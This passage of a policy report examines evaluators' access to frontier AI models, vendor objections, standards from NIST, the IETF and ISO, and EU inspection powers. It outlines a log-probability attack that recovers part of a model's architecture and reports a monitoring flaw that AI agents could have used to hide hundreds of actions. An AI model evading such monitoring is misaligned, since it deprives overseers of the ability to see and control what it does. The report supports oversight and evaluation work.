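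The second reason is plausible, but it could apply to almost anything that makes Anthropic's research effective. It also can't be separated from the first, since anything that sped up a rival would shrink Anthropic's lead. Readers who haven't seen the material can't judge whether the redactions went too far, but METR may be able to. Its opinion on this would be worth more than either company's general assurances about openness.

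Vendors also worry about what their own staff tell evaluators. In October OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

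In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, other employees may now be more guarded with evaluators. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

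Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish a training recipe and a fair reason to make the evaluators who see it sign a nondisclosure agreement, but it is a poor reason to refuse signed statements or yes-or-no answers. When METR evaluated GPT-5, for example, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Charnock and colleagues class such answers as a minimal form of disclosure. OpenAI's answer reveals almost nothing to rivals, although evaluators who can't see the internal results have to trust that it is true.

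### Copying a model through its API

Rivals can also learn from a model without a leak. They may be able to work out parts of its design from the numbers its API returns, or they can train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how log-probabilities can give away part of a model. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every possible token. The list is usually much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores can't all vary independently. Suppose a toy model has two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, and four tokens whose scores are

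*a*, *b*, 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b*

Someone who sees the scores for several prompts will notice that the last two can always be calculated from the first two and conclude that the model uses two internal numbers. The same reasoning can reveal how many internal numbers a real model uses, which is part of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with deeper access, such as to activations and gradients, might recover whole layers or even weights.

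Real APIs return scores only for the most likely tokens, so the attack also needs a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they choose. At the time, OpenAI's API allowed this for up to 300 tokens.

This is a good reason not to offer everybody log-probabilities together with that setting, but a weak objection to the monitoring that Chauvin and colleagues propose, which sends the same letter, "x", every time. A fixed prompt gives almost the same *a* and *b* each time, so the observer keeps seeing one set of scores and can't find the pattern. Vendors could offer log-probabilities for a single prompt with the setting turned off. The evaluator should choose the prompt, because a dishonest vendor that knew it in advance could send just that request to the genuine model. The vendor could limit how many different prompts each evaluator may use.

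Reasoning text is probably worth more to a rival than answers alone, since it also shows how to work through a problem. Anthropic tightened its checks on reasoning blocks to stop users from extracting this text. Hiding it also benefits vendors commercially, because customers can't count the reasoning tokens they pay for. The risk of copying is still real, and it grows with the number of customers who can collect the text.

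Showing a model's reasoning to a few evaluators under contract is much less risky. Sato, who works at METR, lists what METR redacted from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of the assurance checklist, background on an interim report, and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. So OpenAI had let an evaluator read text that it doesn't give to ordinary customers. Sato says the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone.

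Even direct competitors have allowed each other some access. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes tests published in August 2025, for which both companies relaxed some safeguards on their public models. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes. Anthropic could not have ended the access this way if OpenAI had held a copy of the weights.

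If companies that sell rival models can test each other's through an API, it is hard to see why a nonprofit evaluator should get less access. The objection that rivals could copy a model barely applies to hashes and inference receipts, because a rival can't train a model on a hash.

### Leaks and misuse

Some of what evaluators need, such as a model without refusal training or details of how a filter works, could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to carry out a cyberattack. They also note that transcripts of a vendor's own tests may contain information about specific pathogens or about weaknesses in its safeguards.

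Attackers also target evaluators. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole an API key in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. The stolen key worked only with public models. If it had given access to a model without safeguards, the thief could have done far more harm before METR cancelled the key.

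Giving evaluators copies of the weights would be worse still, and a vendor would be right to refuse. Suppose five organisations each hold a copy, and each has a 2% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and nobody can revoke a stolen copy.

But evaluators can do most of their work on the vendor's machines, where supervised outsiders add little to the risk the vendor already takes with its own staff. Outside evaluators may even make the vendor more secure. The Straits Times reported that when METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.

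OpenAI received a 61-page report on that test, and the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. Secrecy made sense while attackers, or the agents themselves, could have used the flaws. Once an independent party has confirmed OpenAI's fixes, there is much less reason to withhold those details. A contract could give each security redaction a review date, after which the vendor would have to justify it again.

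The security objection barely applies to the hospital's question, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the hospital's model has the same hash as last month. Attackers who saw a notice that a filter had changed might know when to try again, but the vendor could send the notice only to affected customers, without describing the change.

### Customers' privacy

The hospital's requests contain patients' records, and patients haven't agreed to let AI evaluators read them. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a contract that restricts what the vendor may do with such records. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for sharing personal data. A vendor that gave every evaluator complete logs could break the law as well as its contract.

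Privacy is therefore a strong reason to withhold customers' prompts and the model's replies. Anthropic withholds customer data even from the METR team, which otherwise has much the same access as employees. That means METR could test the filter on invented patients, for example, but couldn't confirm from real traffic how often it fails at hospitals.

Vendors can often answer questions about a model's failures without showing anyone their customers' text. A program in a secure enclave could count the failures, or a customer such as a hospital could agree to share a sample of its own requests after removing patients' names. Privacy is no reason to withhold version lists and is seldom a good reason to withhold logs of internal tests.

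A vendor's own practice helps show how strong this objection is. If its staff may read flagged prompts to investigate misuse, the vendor has already accepted that some people need to see them. The contract might allow only employees to read them, but the vendor could write the next one to include a named evaluator bound by the same duty of confidence.

Vendors have a good reason to withhold legally privileged information, because they would ask their lawyers for frank advice less often if evaluators could read it. But a vendor might have its lawyers commission an incident review and then argue that the whole review is privileged. In US law, the privilege generally protects communications between client and lawyer, not the underlying facts. An access agreement should say that evaluators still get the original logs, alerts and messages, regardless of who reviewed them later.

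### Staff time and delays

To give outsiders access, vendor staff must set up accounts, find documents, supervise visitors and decide what the visitors may publish. Charnock and colleagues point out that the employees with the right experience may be too busy to do this. Adding safeguards against leaks takes even more of their time.

Testing can also delay a release. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most model evaluations. If a vendor releases a model every ten weeks and pauses other work until the evaluators finish, the evaluation takes up 40% of the cycle. If the evaluators work alongside the vendor's own testers, there may be no delay. The model might change during those four weeks, so the evaluators would need a few days at the end to repeat their most important tests on the final version. Evaluators who had worked inside the company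 during training would need less time before release, because they would know the model and have their software ready.

Useful evaluations can be small. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The work must have taken some of Anthropic's time too, but that is a small burden for learning about the vulnerabilities before an attacker or a misbehaving agent could exploit them.

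Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle evaluators' requests and using standard terms so that companies don't have to negotiate every contract from scratch. Good records would save time too. For example, OpenAI could easily have recorded the timestamps it was unable to reconstruct during the Hugging Face investigation.

There are also few qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges for their proposal is increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was, at least for the best-known groups. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Training people takes longer. The shortage is a reason to start with the most capable models, but it doesn't affect automatic checks such as the hospital's, which need no evaluator once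 somebody has approved the reference values.

The computing power those checks need depends on the method. Enclaves on current GPUs may slow a model by only a few per cent. Zero-knowledge proofs need far more. Even the recent prototypes FlashProve and Sable take between 41 and 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and older systems took much more. A vendor can therefore reasonably refuse to prove every reply, but the overhead of proofs is not a reason to refuse hardware attestation. Fixed version names and change notices add even less overhead, because the vendor's own engineers need to know what is running anyway.

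### Supervised access

Most of the remedies for leaks come from other industries. Charnock and colleagues describe several of them, and Reuters' reports show that vendors already use or are considering some. Each deals with a particular problem and leaves another:

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that run on the vendor's machines | Theft of a copy of the weights | Detailed outputs may still reveal part of the design |
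| Temporary accounts limited to the task | Use of old or unnecessary logins | An intruder can do harm before the account expires |
| Reading rooms and vendor-owned devices | Copying of documents | Evaluators remember what they read, and the vendor may see their notes |
| Escorts | Visits to systems outside the agreement | Staff may speak less freely with a colleague listening |
| A record of everything evaluators open | Undetected misuse of access | The vendor learns which leads they are following |
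| Limits on working for rivals | Transfer of knowledge between companies | Fewer people are available to do the work |

Several of these measures let the vendor watch the people who are examining it. That matters little when evaluators are testing whether the model reveals patients' details, but a lot when they are investigating whether managers ignored a warning. In that kind of investigation, a security team that doesn't report to those managers could keep the record of what evaluators open and consult it only if the team suspects a leak. Interviews with staff should be private, as METR asked in its October proposal, according to Reuters.

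The rules on working for rivals should apply to individuals rather than whole organisations. One measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR could not have had a team at Anthropic and also signed an agreement with OpenAI. Every vendor would need its own evaluators, and nobody could compare vendors from the inside. With separate teams, METR can work with both companies, provided that the teams don't share what they learn.

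Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest involving the vendors they evaluate. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. A large consulting firm could afford to lose one evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit could, but it may also hope to sell the vendor other services. A common fund that vendors pay into, with somebody else choosing the evaluator, would address both problems.

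### Redactions and the right to object

Supervision controls accidental leaks, but what evaluators publish depends on the redaction rules. These rules have varied widely, even among METR's own projects.

In the summer trial at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what the company had redacted, so readers could not tell how much was missing. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no additional redacted information from any of them was important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. METR (2026) went further in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted original and then assessing the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

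Such a review is probably the best remedy for disputes like the one over McCandlish's redactions. The public still can't see the evidence, but an outsider who has seen it can say whether the vendor's explanation is reasonable. METR's October agreement with Anthropic gives it the right to state its judgment publicly.

Someone other than the evaluator should be able to read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. The evaluator could publish a hash of the full report with the summary. If OpenAI gave its 61 pages to a regulator two years later, the regulator could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them.

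Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which give new evaluators fewer rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and broader publication rights after the review. A trial period is reasonable for an organisation that hasn't handled such secrets before, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic, which will decide whether to move it up a tier. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing the conditions for moving up and basing them on security and competence alone.

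Even experienced evaluators feel some of this pressure. NPR describes their relationship with the companies as lopsided, partly because there are no uniform rules. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from these edits, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. A right to object to redactions can't solve that problem, because evaluators may leave out a criticism before the vendor asks them to. They would have less reason to do so if the vendor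 had to let them back in regardless of what they wrote.

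## What have NIST and other standards bodies done?

Standards bodies have written several parts of an attestation interface, but no agreed standard combines them. The IETF has formats for the evidence a chip provides, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing a model's files. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has worked mostly on how to test models and report the results. Even with all of this, the hospital would have no standard way to ask a vendor which weights and filters produced a summary.

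NIST writes guidance but can't force vendors to follow it. Its unit for testing frontier models was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but by October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order that, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the unit's published work has the old name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's duties, which include helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers.

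### How voluntary guidance becomes common

NIST's guidance spreads when a contract, a law or another standard adopts it. One example is OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which does for security controls (measures such as requiring two-factor login) roughly what an attestation interface would do for models. Cloud firms that sell to the US government have to document hundreds of these controls, traditionally in long text documents that an assessor had to read. OSCAL puts the same information into files that software can read.

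Suppose somebody wrote a control that requires a filter against disclosing patients' details. OSCAL would handle it as follows:

1. A catalogue gives the control an identifier and fixed wording.
2. A profile lists the controls that a certain kind of buyer requires, such as hospitals.
3. The vendor's security plan describes how its filter meets the control.
4. An assessor's file records how they checked (by examining documents, interviewing staff or testing), when, and whether the vendor satisfied the control. It can link to the evidence and give an expiry date.
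5. If the vendor failed, a plan of action sets out what it will fix and by when.

The hospital's software could then detect that an assessment had expired, or that the vendor had never assessed the filter. The expiry date would also support the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings lapse when their conditions no longer hold. But OSCAL only carries statements and doesn't verify them, so a vendor could still produce a well-formed file that falsely describes a switched-off filter as running.

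NIST released the first full version of OSCAL in June 2021. Three years later, the White House budget office gave federal agencies until July 2026 to make sure their compliance tools could read and produce OSCAL or a successor format. That set the deadline five years after the release, even though the format was free and the government was an obvious user. A format for AI attestations could take as long to reach that point unless a large buyer asks for it early.

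NIST has begun to prepare the same route for AI. In August 2025 it proposed AI versions, called overlays, of its standard security controls. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other federal agencies. According to NIST (2026), the two will write guidelines for assessing AI systems before agencies deploy them and build tools for measuring performance afterwards. A vendor that wanted federal customers would then have a commercial reason to use methods that remain formally voluntary.

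Since March 2025, NIST has also been writing "zero drafts", which are complete first versions of standards that it hands to private-sector committees to adopt, change or drop. Its first two topics are testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a related group that is developing templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. If vendors filled in the same template, the hospital could at least compare their answers. Signing a completed template would make it an attestation of the weakest signed kind.

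### Guidance on tests and their results

The hospital relies on an evaluator's test, so it matters how the evaluator ran and reported it. NIST published a draft on this, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers automated benchmarks, in which software sends a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into three parts: defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

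For the hospital, the first part would rule out using a medical exam as the only test, because a model can pass the exam and still invent diagnoses when it summarises a record. The second part would require the evaluator to use the hospital's own settings. The third should produce a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test.

An interface could take its fields from such a report: the benchmark version, number of questions, settings and scoring method. Today, two vendors might both attest "92% on a privacy test" and mean different things. AI 800-2 could give such claims a common meaning, but the signature or hardware evidence would have to come from elsewhere.

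Comments on the draft of NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, and as of late November 2026 NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. Others already cite the draft, which gives it some influence. In July NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued its own best-practice document and referred readers to AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents. A contract that refers to AI 800-2 should give the draft's date, since NIST may still change the text.

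The NAAIMES document doesn't cover safeguard testing, and AI 800-2 focuses mainly on what models can do. This guidance therefore helps the hospital less with its question about the filter than with its question about invented diagnoses.

A report should also state how much a model's answers vary between runs, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model fails on the same records each time. Suppose that two models each get 90% of summaries right. One always fails on the same tenth of records, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any record. The hospital couldn't tell from an attested score of 90% which model it had bought, but running each summary twice and comparing the results would expose about nine in ten of the second model's errors and none of the first's.

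AI 800-3, which NIST published on 17 February 2026, is about how certain a score is. It separates accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Suppose the evaluator tests 200 invented patient records, and the model gets the same 160 right every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and repeating the test won't change that. But the hospital wants to know about its own patients. If the 200 records are a random sample of such cases, the 95% margin of error is

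1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 5.5 percentage points

and the accuracy on new records is probably between 74% and 86%.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) for this, which estimate the difficulty of the questions as well as the ability of the models. In a simple one, the probability *p* that model *j* answers question *i* correctly follows

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *aⱼ* + *bᵢ*

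where *aⱼ* is the model's ability and *bᵢ* is how easy the question is. The analyst assumes that the values of *b* follow a bell curve. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of average difficulty (*b* = 0), but only a 50% chance on a hard one (*b* = −2).

NIST tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Executive Gov adds that the analyst has to specify the statistical model correctly. If a few records are far harder than a bell curve would predict, the stated margin of error may be too narrow.

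A vendor should sign a statement like "80% on these 200 records, with a range of 74% to 86% for similar ones" rather than just "80%", which is ambiguous. A range is as easy to attest to as a single number, and it lets the hospital judge whether next year's 77% is a real decline.

CAISI is now extending this advice to a harder kind of test, which measures "uplift", or how much a model helps people do something they couldn't do as well without it. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about these measurements (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Uplift studies compare people with and without the model, so no API call can reproduce them, and an interface could only point to a signed report.

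### Tests with secret questions

A test loses its value when its questions get into a model's training data. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions. It will score 68%, and no one could tell from the score alone that memorisation had raised it.

NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme in July 2026. NIST keeps the questions and runs the tests itself. MeriTalk reports that the programme will start with large vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. One group of participants submits models and learns how they compare with others, while a second group submits datasets and learns how leading models perform on them.

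The second option could suit the hospital's evaluator, because NIST invites anybody who accepts its rules. The evaluator could create a set of invented handwritten records, define the task of summarising them, and have the models measured by a body that neither sells models nor works for the vendor. NIST would have to agree to add medical records to its subjects. According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, NIST protects submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category with its own handling rules, and publishes the results.

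NIST warns participants not to expect similar performance on other data or tasks, because AITE has only a few datasets so far. The AITE road map includes hundreds of tasks and fully automatic testing (NIST). At that size, AITE could supply much of the evidence on test results. Each published score would still need to be tied to an exact model, preferably by a hash of its weights, before the hospital could match the score to the model in service.

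CAISI has also worked with Scale AI on hidden tests. In October 2026 they released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use.

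Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it was important to hold the data out so that models had never seen it. The models had not seen it before the first test, but if Scale sent the questions through vendors' ordinary APIs, the vendors have now received all 600. The next round of scores will be reliable only if the vendors have not trained on those questions.

An enclave could reduce this dependence by hiding the questions from the vendor during the test. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, whose software Google and its partners used in the Gemini trial. They will study how to evaluate a system when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards (*Announcement*, 2026). Since private code and legal agreements caused most of the difficulty in OpenMined's earlier trials, a standard contract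 and an agreed list of permitted operations would help as much as new cryptography. So far NIST has announced only research plans, and its examples concern productivity and the workforce rather than proof of which model ran.

### Agents, monitoring and incidents

In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers questions such as on whose behalf an agent is acting. For example, if a hospital's agent asks a laboratory for a blood test result, the laboratory has to decide whether the agent is really the hospital's and whether it may see that patient's data. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: to help industry write standards for agents, support open-source protocols, and fund research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on a concept paper about agent identity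 and authorisation by 2 April.

A standard identity would help the laboratory more than the hospital. The agent would probably prove its identity with a secret key or a token, which would still work if the vendor replaced the model behind the agent with a cheaper one. The service that issues the credential could address this by first checking the model's hash and then issuing a credential that expires after an hour. Every later request would then carry indirect evidence of which model was running.

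NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) plans voluntary guidelines and mentions security evaluations that would let consumers compare products. The initiative is at an early stage, and the public documents from its launch are requests for information rather than specifications.

Agent testing lags behind model testing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only whether an agent had completed its task, such as booking a flight, and missed mistakes along the way (AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). An attested agent test would therefore need a hash of the full transcript as well as the final score. Otherwise, an agent that read the wrong patient's file before finding the right one would pass.

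In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, which collects findings from practitioner workshops and a literature review on how organisations monitor AI after release and what makes this difficult (NIST). It doesn't define a log format. In October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The practices include notifying the government.

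### CAISI's agreements with vendors

CAISI has had more access to frontier models than almost any other outsider. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after its release. Evaluators can work in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a joint task force. Vendors often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests they can accept the risk of a leak under supervision.

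Much less is public about the terms of the agreements. The announcement, as Edwards reports it, doesn't specify a minimum testing time or a right to see weights, training data or internal records. It also leaves open whether a vendor has to act on a finding, whether it can release a model before CAISI has finished, and who may publish what. Without these details, outsiders can't place the agreements on the access scales that Charnock and colleagues or Brundage and colleagues use.

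The same difficulty arises with a separate set of voluntary tests, of models' hacking abilities, which the White House finalised in August 2026. An official did not immediately tell reporters which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

Even a published CAISI result might describe a different system from the one the hospital uses. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and it often tests models without the filters that customers get. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, nothing public binds CAISI's findings to the configuration that answers the hospital's requests.

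CAISI could easily provide that link. It would record a hash of the weights during the test, compare it with a hash of the deployed model's weights after release, and publish one sentence saying whether the two matched. The right to test deployed models might allow that comparison. The published sentence would reveal no vulnerabilities or trade secrets. The hospital would still have to trust CAISI, but not the vendor, on this point.

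It is unclear whether CAISI could take on such a role. AP reported on 8 November that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems no longer appeared. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. The latest assessments on CAISI's pages cover DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so they don't give buyers an independent check on closed American models.

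AP's sources are anonymous. Some people argue that a closer link to the White House could bring CAISI more money and prominence. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The November draft on uplift shows that CAISI still publishes guidance, so the halt seems to affect findings about particular systems, which are the part of its work that a relying party can use directly.

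### Formats from the IETF and OpenSSF

The IETF's work is closer to the interface. RFC 9334 left data formats to other documents, and in April 2025 the IETF published one such format, the Entity Attestation Token, as RFC 9711. It defines standard fields for a signed report from a device, including a nonce, measurements of the software and whether debugging is on. Unlike RFC 9334, it is on track to become an internet standard.

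A verifier that supports the token can read reports from different makers' hardware without a separate program for each. The token has no standard field for the hash of a language model's weights or for its system prompt. Anyone can define extra fields, but a customer's software can interpret them only if the vendors agree on their names and meaning.

The same IETF working group has been developing a format for reference values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest. An evaluator could use the format to publish the hashes of the loader and the weights it tested. The format was still a draft at the end of 2025.

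Another group at the IETF, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), deals with the risk that somebody changes such a list later or shows different lists to different people. It works like this:

1. The evaluator signs a statement, such as "these are the hashes of the model and filters we tested on 3 March".
2. A transparency service checks who signed it and adds it to a tamper-evident log.
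3. The service returns a signed proof that the statement is in the log.
4. The hospital gets the statement and the proof together, and can check both without contacting the service.

SCITT began with software, but its statements can be about any file, including model weights or a test report. Its architecture was also a draft in late 2025. SCITT would suit the evaluator's role in the hospital example better than anything NIST has published, because the evaluator issues a few important statements and the hospital checks them many times.

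OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation project, released the first full version of its model-signing tool in April 2025, and NVIDIA uses it to sign the models in its own catalogue. For a closed model, the loader in the enclave would have to check the signature.

Using the same signature across vendors would raise a practical problem because the tool hashes files, and the same weights can be stored in different files. If a host splits one large file into ten smaller ones, the hashes change even though the weights don't. The evaluator and the host would have to agree on one file layout, or a standard would have to define a hash of the weights that doesn't depend on how they are stored.

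### ISO and the European committee

ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations, write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and which records it keeps. Independent bodies can certify that a company meets the standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

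Such a certificate is a third party's attestation, so it is stronger evidence than the vendor's own word. But it covers the company's management, so the vendor can change the model, the system prompt and the filters without affecting it. The hospital could reasonably ask for a certificate when it chooses a vendor, but can't use it to check a reply.

SC 42 has also been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems, and a series of standards on testing them. The logging standard could specify which events a system should record, but it could not establish whether a vendor's log is complete.

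The European committee, JTC 21, has the strongest legal position of these bodies. The European Commission asked it and its parent organisations for standards on ten subjects, including record-keeping, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the EU's AI Act, a legal presumption that NIST can't offer.

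This process is slow. The original deadline was April 2025, but the first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, did so that October. The request also concerns only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. The general-purpose models these systems are built on are covered by separate duties and, for now, the Code of Practice. A European standard might therefore require the company that sells a hospital a complete product to keep logs, without specifying what the model's vendor must supply for them.

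### Which claims have no standard

The table sets this work against the five groups of claims that an outsider may want checked.

| Claim | Closest work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | IETF tokens for chips' evidence; OpenSSF signatures | An agreed hash for a closed model and a call that returns it |
| Configuration and safeguards | NIST's proposed security controls for AI | A common list of the parts that count, with a version or hash for each |
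| Test results | AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and AITE | A signed result that identifies the configuration tested |
| Use and incidents | ISO's logging draft; NIST's work on agent identity and incidents | A way to show that the records are complete |
| Facts about training | NIST's documentation templates | A way to check the answers |

Model identity is the closest to having a standard, because mostly details remain to be agreed. Test results are the next closest, because NIST and SC 42 already have the content and SCITT could carry the signed statement.

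Configuration is harder because vendors build their safeguards differently. One may use a separate model to screen replies, another may rely on refusal training, and a third may change its list of blocked phrases several times a day. A standard that required a hash of "the safeguards" would let each vendor decide what the word covers. A vendor could hash the screening model but not the threshold at which it blocks a reply, then raise that threshold until the filter blocked almost nothing. For the hospital, a standard would need to cover at least the threshold, the rules and whether the filter was on for its account.

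No standard lets an outsider check a vendor's claims about training. A vendor can state on a template whether it trained on patient records, and a signature can make it responsible for that answer. Proving the answer would require something like re-running parts of the training, which is still a research proposal.

The two proposals closest to a specification for frontier model APIs are Tsyrulnikov's draft for inference receipts and OPAQUE's competing format, TRACE. Tsyrulnikov's draft would have more authority if an IETF working group adopted it. TRACE has the support of larger companies, but the companies named as its developers make hardware and security software. A format for model APIs also needs the participation of the vendors that run those APIs.

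None of the NIST projects described here has the stated aim of producing such a specification. It is unclear whether a committee elsewhere has started one, and ISO committees do much of their early drafting in private. A formal project would have to decide things that chip makers and the IETF cannot decide for it, such as how often a vendor must produce fresh evidence and whether a customer may choose the verifier. Vendors have the most to lose from those decisions, and CAISI already has agreements with five of them.

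## What do laws and government contracts require?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission inspect a frontier model, including its source code and weights. The US government only invites vendors to give it access, and American state laws mostly require vendors to publish statements about safety. None of these measures requires a vendor to show a customer such as the hospital which weights and filters produced a summary.

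A buyer can ask for more than the law requires. In 2024 the US government began collecting signed security forms from its software suppliers, but it dropped the requirement in January 2026. FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, has been moving from written descriptions to evidence that software can check.

### The European Commission's power to inspect models

The AI Act has a set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. GPT, Claude and Gemini all fit this description. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its powers as designed to escalate. A case might go like this:

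1. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, holds an optional "structured dialogue" with the vendor about its tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission requests documents or other information that it needs to assess compliance. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
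3. If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the means of access as "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
4. The Commission fines the vendor or restricts the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the higher figure applies. In extreme cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

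A vendor with annual sales of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

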